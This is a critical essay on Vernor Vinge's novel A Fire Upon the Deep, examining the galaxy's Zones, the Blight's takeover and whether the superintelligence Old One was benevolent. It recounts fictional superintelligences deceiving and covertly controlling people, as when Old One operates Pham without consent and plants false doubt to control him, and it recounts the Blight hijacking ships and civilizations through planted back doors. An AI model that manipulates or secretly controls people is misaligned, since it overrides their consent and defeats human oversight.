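# The Countermeasure and Old One: the defeat of the Blight in Vernor Vinge's A Fire Upon the Deep

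## The novel's galaxy, the Powers and the Blight

*A Fire Upon the Deep* is a science fiction novel, a space opera, by the American writer Vernor Vinge. Tor Books published it in April 1992, and it shared the 1993 Hugo Award for Best Novel with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*. In the novel, a hostile superintelligence wakes, a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of thinking. The characters call it the Blight, or the Perversion. It is defeated by an ancient device called the Countermeasure, which makes advanced thought impossible across a vast part of the galaxy, and by the help that another superintelligence, Old One, gives while dying.

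Vinge (1944–2024) was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he retired to write full-time. Outside fiction he is best known for the idea of a technological singularity. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. If he was right, there should be no human starship captains in the far future to write about. *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on the novel's prequel, presents the novel's galaxy as his solution to this problem. Physics keeps superhuman minds out of most of space, so people can still have adventures there.

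In 1993 the electronic publisher ClariNet issued an edition of the novel with Vinge's working notes, which had made up about a quarter of the manuscript files. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge warns that the notes are "often cryptic, repetitive, and inconsistent" and that some discuss problems he later solved. The notes are therefore evidence of what he was considering as he wrote, but not of what happens in the story.

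### The four Zones

Vinge divides the Milky Way into four concentric Zones. Machines think better and ships can go faster the farther a Zone is from the galactic core. Living brains suffer less than automation, except at the very centre. *A Finite Future* credits the superhuman intelligences with dividing up the galaxy, but the characters do not know whether the Zones are natural or made. In chapter 8, the records available to them go back billions of years and show only that there have always been Zones, perhaps slightly farther out than they are now.

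Around the core are the Unthinking Depths, where even biological intelligence fails. Pham Nuwen, a human trader, describes his journey there in chapter 7. He had joined a fleet of twenty ships heading inward, on the theory that any elder races must live where the stars are densest. After a thousand years and 250 light-years, the ships began to drop out of contact, some after computer failures and some through gross incompetence. Nobody aboard connected this with the region of space they were entering. Pham remembers his crew "staggering around at about IQ 60" and himself fooling with the life support, which probably killed them.

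Next comes the Slow Zone, or Slowness, where Earth lies and where humans evolved. Nothing there can travel faster than light. The Qeng Ho, Pham's trading people, reach almost a third of light speed and spend decades in frozen sleep between ports. In chapter 7 Ravna Bergsndot, the novel's other main human character, reflects that natives of the Slowness have the same possible intelligence as natives of the Zone above it. SF Encyclopedia describes the Slow Zone as allowing only limited AI, but Vinge was less sure. In a working note to chapter 7, he reasons that a machine equal to a human should be able to run there, but that the computing needed to build one from scratch would take longer than civilizations in the Slowness normally last.

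The Beyond, where most of the novel happens, begins roughly where faster-than-light travel becomes possible. It includes the stars about four-fifths of the way out from the galaxy's centre and much of the space above and below the galactic disk. Faster-than-light communication and antigravity also work there, and machines can match human intelligence. These technologies work much better higher in the Beyond. A starship makes one light-year per day at the Bottom (chapter 7). At Harmonious Repose, a port somewhat higher up, a ship in good repair could make two light-years per hour (chapter 26), and in the Middle Beyond the heroes cover 150 light-years in three hours (chapter 16). Equipment degrades as it is taken lower. Brain-computer links are worn every day at the Top but are inefficient in the Middle Beyond, and force-field pressure suits last only a few weeks in the low regions. The finest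 devices have to come from higher up, because only nearly sentient factories can make them.

The Transcend lies past the Beyond and includes the outer reaches of the spiral arms and most of what is more than forty thousand light-years from the centre. It is the only place where anyone can build a truly superhuman mind. SF Encyclopedia's entry is misleading because it places superhuman AIs in the Beyond as well, whereas Vinge reserves them for the Transcend in chapter 7. The border is blurred, though, and Ravna meets customers from the High Beyond who, with their machines, "teetered on the edge of transsapience".

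The borders also move. The surface of the Slow Zone is hard to detect from a distance and shifts over short periods, so ships built for the Bottom carry a slower-than-light engine and sleep capsules in case the Slowness overtakes them (chapter 16). A light-year that takes one day to cross at the Bottom takes more than three years at the speed of a Qeng Ho ship. A sudden outward shift of the Slow Zone's surface is called a surge. One surge temporarily traps the heroes mid-voyage, and a far larger one comes at the end of the book.

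### The Powers

The Powers are the superintelligent beings of the Transcend. Races have always climbed out of the Slowness into the Beyond, and some go on into the Transcend, where they become Powers "or their prey" (chapter 8). A race may be trying to transform itself, or it may only want better computers, which win almost any economic or military contest in the Beyond. In both cases it builds things that may be cleverer than their builders. In chapter 7, Ravna says that superhumanity can happen so fast in the Transcend that it destroys its creators.

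Few Powers stay in contact with the Beyond for more than five or ten years. After that they lose interest, turn into something else, or die, and nobody below can tell which. Beyonders have a million explanations, thousands of them supposedly from the Powers themselves. Ravna prefers the simplest one, that intelligence goes with flexibility and change. Animals change at the pace of evolution. Once a race of human ability has technology, it reaches the limits of its Zone in a few thousand years. A Power has no such limit and can outgrow its former self within a decade. This is why the staff at Relay, a great communications hub, jokingly call a Power they have known for eleven years "Old One". The company that runs Relay has lasted fifty thousand years, and its managers doubt that a Power could pay them in anything that would still work after so long.

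Beyonders call the study of the Powers Applied Theology. "Theology" is a fair name because the students are so far below what they study. Ravna asks in chapter 8 how long a fish would have to study "to understand human motivation", and admits that the analogy is poor, though it is the only safe one she has. People do kind, cruel, ingenious and murderous things to animals, and she expects a million elaborations of each from the Powers. Scholars can still sort the Powers by past behaviour. Relay's marketing department believes Old One is a variant on the "Type 73 pattern", a kind that is rarely malicious. The study is "applied" because of greed for devices from the Top and the Transcend, which are the greatest physical wealth in the Beyond. Perhaps a third of the subject is about how to approach the Powers without being harmed.

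The Zones protect everyone else from the Powers. Ravna pictures the peoples of the Beyond as living deep in an ocean and the Powers as living on its surface, where they can fish or drop poison but cannot effectively come down. She thinks human-level minds would probably not exist without that barrier.

### The plot

Researchers from Straumli Realm, a human civilization in the High Beyond, open a lost archive in the Transcend and follow its recipes, which are instructions for building a machine or a mind. The result is the Blight, which takes over the laboratory and then the Realm, though one freighter escapes with many of the children. The freighter also carries the Countermeasure, without the Blight's knowledge.

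The freighter lands on Tines' World, at the Bottom of the Beyond. The Tines are dog-like creatures with medieval technology, and a pack of them forms one person. A local faction ruled by Steel kills the adults, Arne and Sjana Olsndot, and keeps their young son Jefri, whom Steel deceives and uses. Their daughter Johanna ends up with Steel's enemy, Woodcarver.

Meanwhile, Ravna is the only human employee at Relay. Old One is buying up the hub's capacity to search for news of the Blight, and has also bought the services of Pham Nuwen, whose frozen body came from a wreck. Two traders, Blueshell and Greenstalk, bring a rumour of the freighter. They are Skroderiders, plant-like beings who depend on wheeled machines called skrodes for movement and short-term memory. Someone gave their race the skrodes in the distant past. Relay contacts Jefri and hires the two traders for a rescue. Then the Blight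 attacks, destroying Relay and killing Old One, which in its last moments forces fragments of its knowledge and purpose, called godshatter, into Pham's brain.

Ravna, Pham and the two Riders flee in the traders' ship, the *Out of Band II*, on a voyage of nearly eight months. While they travel, fanatics who blame humans for the Blight and call themselves the Alliance for the Defense destroy Sjandra Kei, Ravna's home civilization. She and Pham learn that the Blight can take over any Skroderider, and Pham stops trusting Blueshell. Three fleets chase the ship: the Blight's, the Alliance's, and the surviving warships of Sjandra Kei, which sacrifice themselves to slow the other two.

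The *Out of Band II* reaches Tines' World about two days ahead of the Blight. Its crew joins Woodcarver against Steel, and Blueshell dies rescuing Jefri. Pham, guided by the godshatter, sets off the Countermeasure. The Slow Zone surges outward over the Blight, Pham dies, and the others are stranded on a planet now deep in the Slow Zone.

### How the Blight differs from other Powers

A Power that preys on the thinking beings of the Beyond is called a perversion. Perversions are rare, because nearly all Powers, even malevolent ones, have better things to do than what chapter 8 calls "exterminating cockroaches in the wild". They usually arise when a young race trusts the wrong recipe. So when Straumli Realm falls silent, experts on the Net, the Beyond's communications network, think they recognize the cause and classify it as a "Class Two perversion".

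Even so, some of what the Blight does is new to them. It keeps populations alive and controls them. Blueshell, who visited Straum just after the takeover, noticed that certain officials behaved as if they were "somebody's, um, fingers". Clute (2020), in *Introduction*, a preface to the reissued novel, writes of whole populations turned into puppets. SF Encyclopedia describes the Blight as "absorbing" millions of civilizations.

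In chapter 16 the danger seems to be passing. The Blight's growth slows and then stops, as conventional wisdom and Old One had predicted. Observers expect physical death to spread through the conquered region over the next ten years, after which cautious colonists will move back in. Blueshell says cheerfully that the Perversion is "settling into middle age". Relay falls that evening. Old One, speaking through Pham as it dies, says that the Blight is not a Class Two perversion and that it can only guess at the truth: "Something very old, very big."

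The fullest analysis of the Blight comes months later, in a message to the Net from Sandor Arbitration Intelligence, a military corporation of the High Beyond. By then the Blight has wrecked the network at the Top, stolen several archives and killed at least three Powers. Sandor's analysts worry more about its stability than its strength, since there have been perversions almost as powerful before. They see no sign that it is changing inside. An ordinary perversion would tire of the Beyond in a few years, like any other Power, and the survivors could wait it out. The Blight may never lose interest, and they fear "a stable necrosis" in which it is the only mind left in the High Beyond. Ravna's theory that intelligence and change go together implies that such a mind should be inferior to its rivals. Sandor does call the Blight less than a Power in some ways, even though it has killed Powers.

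Sandor's message is still only a posting on the Net of a Million Lies, as its users call it, and its header warns that the sender might be an impostor. The prologue is better evidence because it narrates the Blight's own thoughts. In Vinge (1992), the Blight wakes remembering a dominion it held five billion years earlier and intends to keep it this time. Vinge describes its state using several human emotions, including triumph, then suggests that "simple hunger might be more accurate". A note at that point preserves a line he cut, which describes the Blight as a fungus with no need of emotions: "It simply is, it simply spreads." He cut the line because it conflicted with his description of the Countermeasure.

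## Whether Old One was benevolent

Someone is benevolent toward you if they want your good for its own sake. Other motives can look the same from outside for a while. A harmless neighbour leaves you alone, even when your house is on fire and you need help. A curious one may feed you and keep you healthy until the study is over. Traders help as long as you can pay, and allies help until they have beaten the enemy you share. A person who wants revenge may do more for you than any of these, but may also sacrifice your life to get it. We can distinguish benevolence from these motives by checking whether the help continues when the other motive is absent or gives a reason not to help.

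Old One's benevolence is hard to judge because, for most of the book, Old One appears only as a customer's name or speaks through someone else. In a working note to chapter 7, Vinge notes the idea that Powers only seem capricious "because of our small interface with them", and readers have the same limited view of Old One.

### Eleven years as a customer

The best evidence of Old One's good character is the opinion of the marketing department at the Vrinimi Organization, the company that runs Relay, that its type is rarely malicious. Grondr 'Kalir, Ravna's boss at Vrinimi, adds in chapter 7 that they know which race Old One came from. When Ravna asks whether Old One, their customer, might be the Straumli Perversion, he says it could be only if all the other Powers are fooled too.

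All this bears on whether Old One is dangerous, but it is very little evidence of goodwill. "Rarely malicious" describes how often Powers of that type do harm on purpose, and a Power could fit that description without ever thinking about the Beyond.

Old One is not quite harmless, either. For twenty days before the conversation in chapter 7, it has been taking up more and more of Relay's bandwidth. It now uses almost five percent of the hub's capacity and makes ninety percent of the remote requests to the archive. Grondr's company asks it to send the less urgent data by starship, and it refuses. Windsong, a rival communications company, counts 9,834 complaints about congestion in five hundred hours, each involving services to tens of thousands of planets (chapter 8). Windsong hopes to poach Relay's customers, so it may be exaggerating. But Grondr is also worried. Old One can outbid anyone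 in the Middle Beyond, and if it gets everything it asks for, Relay will have no capacity left for the customers it will need when Old One is gone.

Old One pays for what it takes, and pays extra when it takes more than its share. Up to this point the relationship is trade, though Old One is so rich that it doesn't notice the other customers it keeps waiting.

### How Old One made Pham and then bought him

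Old One most wants to buy a human being. It is a Power, and it has become interested in humans because they woke the Straumli Perversion. The staff at Relay believe they recovered Pham's frozen body from a wreck and revived him themselves, which chapter 7 describes as a near miracle for Middle Beyond technology. Pham is delighted to go. He has already risen from medieval prince to star trader to citizen of the Beyond, and he thinks of the Transcend as Heaven.

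Pham is careful about the terms. He demands a library budget and the freedom to go anywhere in the system, and he insists on talking to Ravna so that he can hear something the company has not planned. Grondr is happy to let her say whatever she likes, since hearing the worst from her should make Pham trust the deal. Privately, Ravna imagines the buyer smearing Pham's ego across a million "death cubes" to run simulations of human nature.

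In chapter 9, Grondr calls Ravna and tells her most of the truth. SuperSummary's study guide, *A Fire Upon the Deep*, recounts that Old One had altered the company's records of the wreck, tampered with the remains, and built Pham itself. Pham had therefore been bargaining carefully with his own maker, through a company that did not know what it was selling. Grondr calls him an "Emissary Device", a human body that Old One can operate directly whenever it has enough bandwidth, and says that his memories are fakes Old One made from human archives.

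SuperSummary accepts this last claim and treats Pham's whole past as fiction. That matches what the characters believe at this point in the book, but chapter 41 makes clear that Pham's mind and memories belong to a man who really lived, though his body is a composite.

Pham Nuwen benefited from being revived. He had died in the deep Slowness, and nobody else in the galaxy was going to give him a second life. When the gaps in his memory upset him, he consoles himself that it "beats being dead". But Old One revived him because it had a use for him. His benefit doesn't show that Old One meant well by him, since farmers also breed animals and keep them healthy for their own purposes, and some are fond of them.

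### An evening with a Power

Old One begins using Pham as a mouthpiece before Ravna knows that this is possible. In chapter 8 she takes him out for the evening and finds that the arrogant boob of that afternoon is now perceptive, a little vulnerable, and good at drawing people out.

Windsong's complaint, which ends the chapter, gives times that can be compared with Ravna and Pham's evening. At twenty-seven seconds past midnight, Relay takes a backbone transceiver away from its ordinary customers because a customer in the Transcend urgently wants the bandwidth. Ravna and Pham arrive at The Wandering Company, a traders' bar, just after midnight and leave after half past two. Relay takes a second transceiver at 2:50 and two more at 3:12, by which time they are in her apartment, where they sleep together. At its height, the customer is using more than sixty percent of Relay's capacity. In a note,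 Vinge asks himself whether the change in Pham's character is too jarring, "even though it is explained later".

Ravna has spent about eight hours with Old One without knowing it. She chose to bring Pham home, but she had no idea anyone else was there, so she cannot have agreed to Old One's presence. Of everything Old One does to a person other than Pham, this seems to me the hardest to reconcile with caring about her. When Old One next speaks to her through him, in chapter 16, it apologizes that it "can't be charming tonight", which suggests that its earlier charm was something it had switched on.

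Ravna, who has studied the Powers for years, has a more mixed reaction. According to SuperSummary, she is angry and afraid when Grondr tells her, but underneath she is triumphant, because nobody from her home world has ever met a Power face to face.

Another of Vinge's notes to chapter 8 helps explain what Old One was after. Vinge finds it ironic that Pham is a foil both for him and for Old One, "and for almost the same purpose". A novelist with a strange galaxy to describe needs an ignorant outsider so that other characters will explain things, and Old One needs one too. That night Blueshell and Greenstalk explain archives, recipes and the fall of Straum to Pham, the puzzled barbarian at their table. They also tell him about the refugee ship, which they have been careful to keep off the public newsgroups. This is a very efficient way for Old One to do research, and nobody else at the table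 knows it is happening.

### The refusal

In chapter 15, Ravna asks Old One to improve the odds of rescuing Jefri, an eight-year-old alone among aliens in the middle of a war. The Vrinimi Organization is by now refitting a ship to fetch him. Ravna argues that the refugees may be carrying a weapon against the Blight.

Pham turns Ravna down, explaining that Old One considers the Blight a nuisance that will destroy itself. She points out that Old One is not operating him at the moment, but he still refuses. Furious, she tells him that his years with the Qeng Ho are a mishmash of scraps from the archives. SuperSummary describes his confidence flickering before he scoffs and walks out.

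In chapter 16 Old One treats the refusal as its own decision, and as a mistake, even though Pham was speaking for himself.

Old One's response to the stranded children is the book's clearest test of its benevolence. It has no enmity toward the Blight to motivate it, because it does not yet take the Blight seriously. It can expect no payment, and helping would cost little for a customer that can outbid anyone in the Middle Beyond. The only reason left to help is that a frightened boy and the other children asleep in the ship's cold boxes need rescuing, whether or not the Blight is about to collapse on its own. A benevolent being with those resources would have done something, but Old One does nothing, and the *Out of Band II* gets no Transcendent equipment.

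Old One may have honestly misjudged the Blight, but that would explain only why it was not alarmed for itself, not why it showed so little concern for the human civilization the Blight had already swallowed. Most observers shared its view of the Blight, whose growth did slow down on schedule. (Vinge admits in a note that he was not sure why it slowed, unless it was preparing to attack Old One.) In chapter 16, when Old One recalls why it had thought so little of its enemy, it calls the Blight a "wimpy cur that fouls its own den". The den was Straumli Realm, where people lived, but Old One expresses disgust at the mess rather than concern for them.

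### The apology

Old One's death scene takes place on a beach at Relay, a week before the rescue ship is due to leave. Pham wanders up to Ravna and the two Skroderiders as they watch the sunset. He tells Ravna he thinks he owes her an apology, and she assumes he is simply making up with her after their quarrel. Then she notices his glassy stare. Her dataset, a wrist computer, shows that a single customer has seized three of Relay's transceivers.

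Old One is fighting for its life thousands of light-years away in the Transcend. It can spare so little attention that it has to control Pham through his "underlying instincts", and he drools and stumbles. When Ravna shouts at Old One, demanding to know what it is doing to him, it replies that it is "making room".

Old One has been trying to work out where it went wrong. It tells Ravna that Powers do struggle with one another, but that the gains from cooperation are normally so great that it had not expected an attack. It had judged the Blight incapable of killing a Power in a billion years, and the Blight is now consuming it.

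Old One then explains why it will help. Helping Ravna earlier, it reflects, probably would not have saved it. Helping her now "will be a measure of", it begins, then breaks off and starts again: "vengeance is a motive you would understand." It is choosing a word she can understand and not exactly saying that it wants vengeance, though readers tend to remember it that way. Its real motive might be nobler than revenge or much uglier, and Ravna cannot find out which. Revenge was probably part of it, since the narrator counts Old One among the avenged in chapter 41.

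I think the sentence before that one is more damaging to the case for benevolence. Old One is apologizing for having refused to rescue a child, Jefri, but it considers only whether rescuing him would have kept Old One alive, not what the refusal meant for him.

Old One's help is real and practical. It has already summoned the *Out of Band II* without anyone's permission. It tells Ravna that Relay has about a thousand seconds left and that she must not use antigravity. When the Docks begin to fall, dozens of people take to the air, and Blueshell wants to do the same. Ravna remembers the warning and makes for higher ground. The antigravity fails, and she later sees hundreds of fliers dying in the gap beneath the platform.

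Old One also needs somebody to carry Pham to the Bottom of the Beyond, and Ravna and the Riders have a ship and a reason to go. An ally that cared only about defeating the Blight would have saved them too. Old One also warns the Vrinimi Organization, which is not making the journey and does not believe the warning. This might count in Old One's favour, but at the time it is commandeering the Organization's transceivers and has good reason to want them to keep working.

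Vinge worried that readers might think the Blight was impersonating its victim, Old One, in this scene. In a note to the same chapter, he looks for a way to head off that theory and adds, "I want it to really be Old One". He therefore meant the motives in the scene to be Old One's, however readers interpret them.

### What it put into Pham, and why it used a person

"And here is my gift to you," Old One tells Ravna, "the best help I have left to give." The gift is for her, but Pham receives it. His face changes from wonder to terror, he screams once, and he collapses in convulsions. When Ravna picks him up, he has no pulse, and she can feel wet cavities under his shirt where there should be flesh. In a note, Vinge supposes that this was receiver equipment and worries that somebody at Relay should have noticed it. The surgeon aboard the *Out of Band II* saves him.

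Months into the voyage, according to SuperSummary's summary of chapter 22, Pham tells Ravna that Old One was frantically forcing information into his mind as it died. She recognizes it as godshatter from her studies in Applied Theology. He understands that the refugee ship carries something that can hurt the Blight, and that he is meant to reach it. Beyond that, he has little access to the information in his mind, which he compares to a god's crowded attic.

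The godshatter works mainly by taking over Pham's mind for a time. Late in the voyage, he spends hours staring at the tracking display or going through the news faster than anyone could consciously read it, while Old One's programs study the ships behind them. Afterwards he cannot give Ravna the details, because during these spells his self-awareness is "on vacation" and his whole mind is doing the computing.

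A Power would presumably prefer to send a better machine than a person, but the Zones rule out most of the alternatives. Old One cannot live below the Transcend, and it cannot steer a puppet at the Bottom from there. Steering one for an evening in the Middle Beyond took more than half the capacity of one of the largest communications hubs in the galaxy. Tines' World is twenty-one thousand light-years from Relay, and the best link Grondr hoped to give the rescue ship was thirty kilobits per second, slower than a 1990s modem. In any case, Relay is about to be destroyed, and Old One with it. Whatever help Old One sends must travel with the ship and work on arrival without further instructions.

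Advanced computers would be little use aboard, because so little memory and software will work at the Bottom, and in chapter 16 Ravna is already choosing which parts of the library to take. A human mind is one of the few sophisticated processors that can make the trip without becoming stupid. The Blight has also spent weeks seeding Relay with microscopic agents that are now killing its best automation. Old One has only minutes to act, and only Pham has its receivers in his body.

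Choosing a human messenger was sensible, and probably forced, but Old One did not ask Pham. In chapter 22 he fears that as the godshatter wakes he will become less human and more of a tool. He insists to Ravna that Old One has not taken him over in the way the Blight takes over Skroderiders, and that he is still in charge of his soul, though he smiles as he says it, knowing that his word proves little. The difference is real, because the godshatter returns control to him between its spells of work, and he tells stories, learns a new language and falls in love. The officials on Straum who were taken over show no sign of being released in this way.

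### The last words

Old One's remnant speaks to Pham once more in chapter 41, just after he has used the godshatter to guide the Countermeasure. He has seconds to live as the Slow Zone closes over them both. Throughout the voyage, the remnant has pushed his mind aside when it needed the space. "For once it was gentle," Vinge writes, and it brushes against him as a person might pet a loyal dog.

Pham has been thinking of himself as a man who never existed, a tool that someone made, used and will now throw away. The ghost tells him he is less a dog than a brave wolf. It did assemble his body from several corpses in the junkyard near Relay, but it could find only one mind to revive, with one set of memories. It admits that it let him think otherwise because he was "so strong I could never control you without first casting you into doubt".

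Pham's childhood on Canberra and his centuries with the Qeng Ho were real. He tries to tell Ravna but cannot. Vinge's 1999 prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky*, shows part of that earlier life.

The confession makes Old One's treatment of him look worse. It reveals that Old One took a real man and got him to believe he was a forgery, whereas a reader could previously suppose that Old One had built an artificial man who suffered from knowing he was artificial. In chapter 22 he is afraid that his past is an implanted lie, and in chapter 25, months after Old One's death, Ravna notices him stumble over a memory and try to hide his panic. Vinge describes the withheld truth in a note as part of the "control structuring" of the godshatter, so the deception kept working after Old One was gone.

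It also worked through people who were trying to be honest. Grondr passed on what he believed were the facts, and Ravna believed him and angrily repeated them to Pham. Later she comforted him by saying that he was human now, whatever he had been before. She loved him but still thought his stories were made up. Pham's resulting doubt could help a controller, because a man who suspects he was made for an errand to the bottom of the galaxy may find it harder to refuse than a shipmaster who is sure of who he is.

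### The best case on each side

A defence of Old One should start with those same last seconds. The Countermeasure has defeated the Blight, so Old One has its revenge, if it wanted revenge, and Pham can do nothing more for it. Its ghost is about to disappear for good and will never enjoy his gratitude. Yet it tells the dying man what he most wants to know, and praises him: "More a brave wolf, you are, Pham Nuwen." If benevolence can be detected only by ruling out every other motive, Vinge comes close to doing that here.

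In his notes for the scene, Vinge wrote that the truth about Pham's memories comes out "as a last kindness". In the published version, barriers slip aside in Pham's mind, and this is either the last failure of Old One's control or its final gift. The narrator remarks that it no longer matters which. That is true for Pham, but it matters a good deal for judging Old One, because a failure of control would not be an act of kindness. Still, the spoken words and the gentleness do seem deliberate. Some of the credit may belong to a smaller mind than Old One's, since by then the ghost had spent most of a year in a human head.

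The other half of the same speech is enough to argue that Old One was not benevolent. According to the speech, Old One could not control Pham "without first casting you into doubt." It wanted control, saw that an honest account of Pham's past would get in the way, and took that past from him. It returns his past at the end, once the theft has served its purpose. Most people would be glad if someone who had wronged them did this, but would hesitate to call that person a benefactor. Old One's other actions also count against it. It deceives Ravna into an intimacy she had not agreed to, leaves Jefri's fate to chance, and offers help on the day its own death makes helping useful to it.

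I find a small remark earlier in chapter 41 more revealing than the talk of vengeance. As Pham begins to understand what the Countermeasure is, he reports that the ghost of Old One is amused, and that seeing something beyond the Powers "was almost worth dying for". Curiosity is the one motive Old One shows from its first appearance to its last. It had emptied an archive, bought Pham and sat up half the night in a bar with two Skroderiders, all to find things out.

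On balance, the case against Old One's benevolence is stronger. Old One was seldom cruel, and it came to admire Pham. But it gave the help that mattered against the Blight just after becoming the Blight's victim, and it had declined when asked to help for the children's sake alone. Its kindness at the end was probably genuine, but it came very late and changed only how Pham died.

### Pets, livestock and Good's rule

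The loyal dog and brave wolf in the compliment are still animals, and they recall a comparison Ravna made in chapter 8, on the evening when Old One was listening. She compared the many things people do to animals with what Powers may do to people. If she is right, the question of whether Powers are benevolent may have no single answer, because the same person can spoil a cat, eat a pig and poison a rat in one day without feeling any contradiction.

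Vinge (1993) made the same comparison in his own voice in *Technological Singularity*, eleven months after the novel appeared. He first gave the essay as a talk, "The Coming Technological Singularity", at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. After arguing that superhuman minds are coming, he considers how bad life among them might be. He thinks extinction is possible but perhaps not the most frightening outcome, and he asks readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals.

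He next describes something close to Pham's job. A superhuman mind might still use minds of human ability as components. Some might do only signal processing. Others might seem quite human, except for a single-minded dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. Pham spends part of the voyage as such a component, sorting enemy ships for a dead Power with the lights off. He returns to himself afterwards, though the minds in the essay may not.

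The essay also describes a more hopeful outcome. Vinge suggests that if people could shape the change to suit themselves, they might become their own successors, and the memory of their roots would soften whatever injustice followed. Anyone who chose to remain an ordinary human could hope for benign treatment, perhaps including the appearance of being master to godlike slaves. Even in this future, then, the stronger party may be lying to its dependants, though more kindly than Old One lied to Pham. The hope also relies on the successors having human roots. Old One rose from a race known to Grondr, but not from humans, and nothing in its past gave it a special reason to be tender toward us.

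Analogies of this kind support only limited conclusions. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University includes in a collection of old predictions, Vinge likened the end of the human era to the rise of humans within the animal kingdom, then called what lies beyond that point "completely unknowable". Ravna also openly admitted that her analogy was weak. Humans are kind to dogs probably in part because we are mammals who raise helpless young, and because we bred dogs for thousands of years to please us. A Power might lack such habits or have better ones.

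One possible reason for a superior mind to be good to an inferior one comes from I. J. Good, the British mathematician who in 1965 described how machines that design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". Good proposed a Meta-Golden Rule, which Vinge paraphrases in the essay as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge thinks the idea is wonderful, but reports that most of his friends don't believe in it because it is so hard to say what anyone gains by following it.

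Self-interest gives less reason to treat inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us than to follow the ordinary golden rule. Between equals, decent treatment can benefit both sides. I help you this year, you help me next year, and if either of us cheats, the other can stop. An inferior has little to offer in return and no way to punish me. My superiors might reward me for how I treat those below me, but only if they are watching and happen to care. Vinge is modestly hopeful. He suggests that if human beings could manage to live by the rule, that might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is in this universe.

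Old One plainly did not live by it. For eleven years Old One had no obvious reason to, since as far as anyone at Relay knew, nothing was above a Power. It had guessed that something might be (chapter 41), but it was rich and busy, and the guess was easy to ignore. It apologized to Ravna on the first evening when it was itself the weaker party.

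## What the Countermeasure is and why it lay in the Blight's archive

In its last minutes, Old One told Ravna to go to the Bottom and "get the", but never finished the sentence (chapter 16). It presumably meant the Countermeasure. SF Encyclopedia calls the device a "McGuffin", an object that matters in a story because everybody is chasing it. The label fits most of the book, since the characters cross a good part of the galaxy to reach something none of them can describe. Vinge splits the explanation among three places: the prologue, which never names the device; a message that arrives during the voyage; and a few remarks Pham makes while the device is killing him.

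### The escape from the High Lab

In the prologue, Vinge (1992) puts the archive deep under a moonlike planet orbiting a dim red star, just past the edge of the Beyond. It is a single room of densely stored information that has been off the Net for perhaps five billion years. A small company of "archaeologist programmers" from Straum brings families and sets up a base there called the High Lab. They expect to stay one to five years, learn a valuable secret or two, and sell the location. They feel safe because the archive is only a library, and nothing in it is alive or can run by itself.

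To read the archive, though, the humans have to build what it describes. They follow its recipes to make new computers, which then run further recipes. After about a year the local network has become superhuman almost without anyone noticing, and the machines the humans brought are only terminals for it. Even the safety precautions come from the archive. On its advice, supply ships rarely visit, so only an armed frigate and an empty container ship stand on the landing field. The narrator calls this advice "a ruse to enable the Trap".

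Then two minds inside the network begin to talk. They are copies of two researchers, Arne and Sjana Olsndot, made a few weeks earlier when the humans started running "ego-level programs". The copies know that the network is turning into a Power. They call it the evil, think it is three days old, and cannot understand why it has not found them. One reasons that if they still exist, the humans must have dug up more than one great evil. "Perhaps they found two," says the other. The first, who is more hopeful, suggests an antidote.

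The real Arne and Sjana are meanwhile standing in a disused tunnel with their helmets touching so nobody can overhear them. The copies can see them, and assume the dust on the floor is transmitting every word to the Power. The copies decide to conspire as well. They spread their consciousness thinly across the network and eventually form a plan, which the narrator describes only as a deception that will be worthless unless they can also get word to the outside.

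Vinge now switches to the Blight's point of view, less than an hour before it is ready to spread between the stars. For days it has watched the humans load their children into the freighter in frozen sleep and refit the frigate. It has let them continue because they amuse it and are still somewhat useful. The archive bothers it more. It expects to find something else deep in the recipes, which it either learned in its fall or inherited from its enemies. Instead it finds gaps and failed checksums (numbers stored with data to show whether the data has changed), and age explains only some of the damage.

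The ships take off with almost half the humans. A low-level part of the Blight, checking the humans' oldest records as a precaution, finds an inventory entry for a "quantum data container, quantity (1)", loaded onto the frigate a hundred hours before. The Blight abandons its orderly schedule, disposes of everyone left in the Lab, and in ten seconds changes more than a human civilization would in ten thousand years.

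The Blight still has no weapon on the ground except a communications laser, which could not melt steel at that range. The frigate's crew have shut down most of their sensors so that it cannot talk to them, but they can't shut down the one that monitors the faster-than-light drive, because the ship needs it to jump. The Blight shines its laser on that sensor and enters the ship's software through a back door it installed earlier. It is a few milliseconds too late, because the drive has already committed to a jump that nobody now controls, and the frigate explodes.

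The freighter is two hundred thousand kilometres away when it jumps and vanishes. The Blight hardly notices. A few humans have escaped, and "the universe was welcome to them". It wonders only afterwards how mere humans could have fooled it, so it inspects itself and finds blind spots, "carefully installed from the beginning, and not by the humans". It concludes that the poison that destroyed it long ago was born alongside it at the Lab. It hunts down whatever copies of the poison it can find, then relaxes.

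### What readers have to infer

Vinge never states in the prologue what the freighter is carrying, and a reader who trusted the Blight would think the Countermeasure had burned with the frigate. Readers learn otherwise in chapter 41, when Ravna finds the device growing out of the freighter's walls and Pham calls it the thing the Straumers brought. In a working note from January 1991, Vinge explains that he hid this because the Blight had to be unaware that the Countermeasure had escaped, or it would have prepared for trouble in the Low Beyond.

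The data container was therefore probably bait, and it was convincing because such an object might hold a piece of the archive. Vinge does not reveal what was inside. It could have been empty or held a second, genuine copy of the Countermeasure. The best argument that it was bait is that the conspirators, Arne and Sjana, took the slow freighter and left the warship, with its better navigation computers, to others. Those aboard the warship seemed to the Blight to know that they were rescuing more than themselves. If they were decoys, somebody had lied to them too, and Vinge leaves open whether the human Arne and Sjana knew about the deception.

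A reader's analysis, matt.sh's *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep*, credits the scheme to the copies in the network and supposes that they could hide in an "information void" the Countermeasure cast around itself. That would explain why the Blight had not found them. But whoever left the Countermeasure in the archive may instead have tampered with the Blight's recipe, so that any Blight built from it could not see its enemy. That would also fit blind spots present "from the beginning". Unlike the void, it would explain the damage in the archive that age did not cause.

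The blogger at matt.sh also wonders whether the Countermeasure was a physical object buried at the site or a set of instructions. Instructions seem more likely, because the archive holds only information and the Blight looks for the missing piece among the recipes. In that case, somebody at the Lab, or some part of the network, built the Countermeasure alongside the Blight. The two even look related, since the Blight's machinery curls out of the walls like mold and Ravna thinks of the early Countermeasure as scum in the walls of the freighter.

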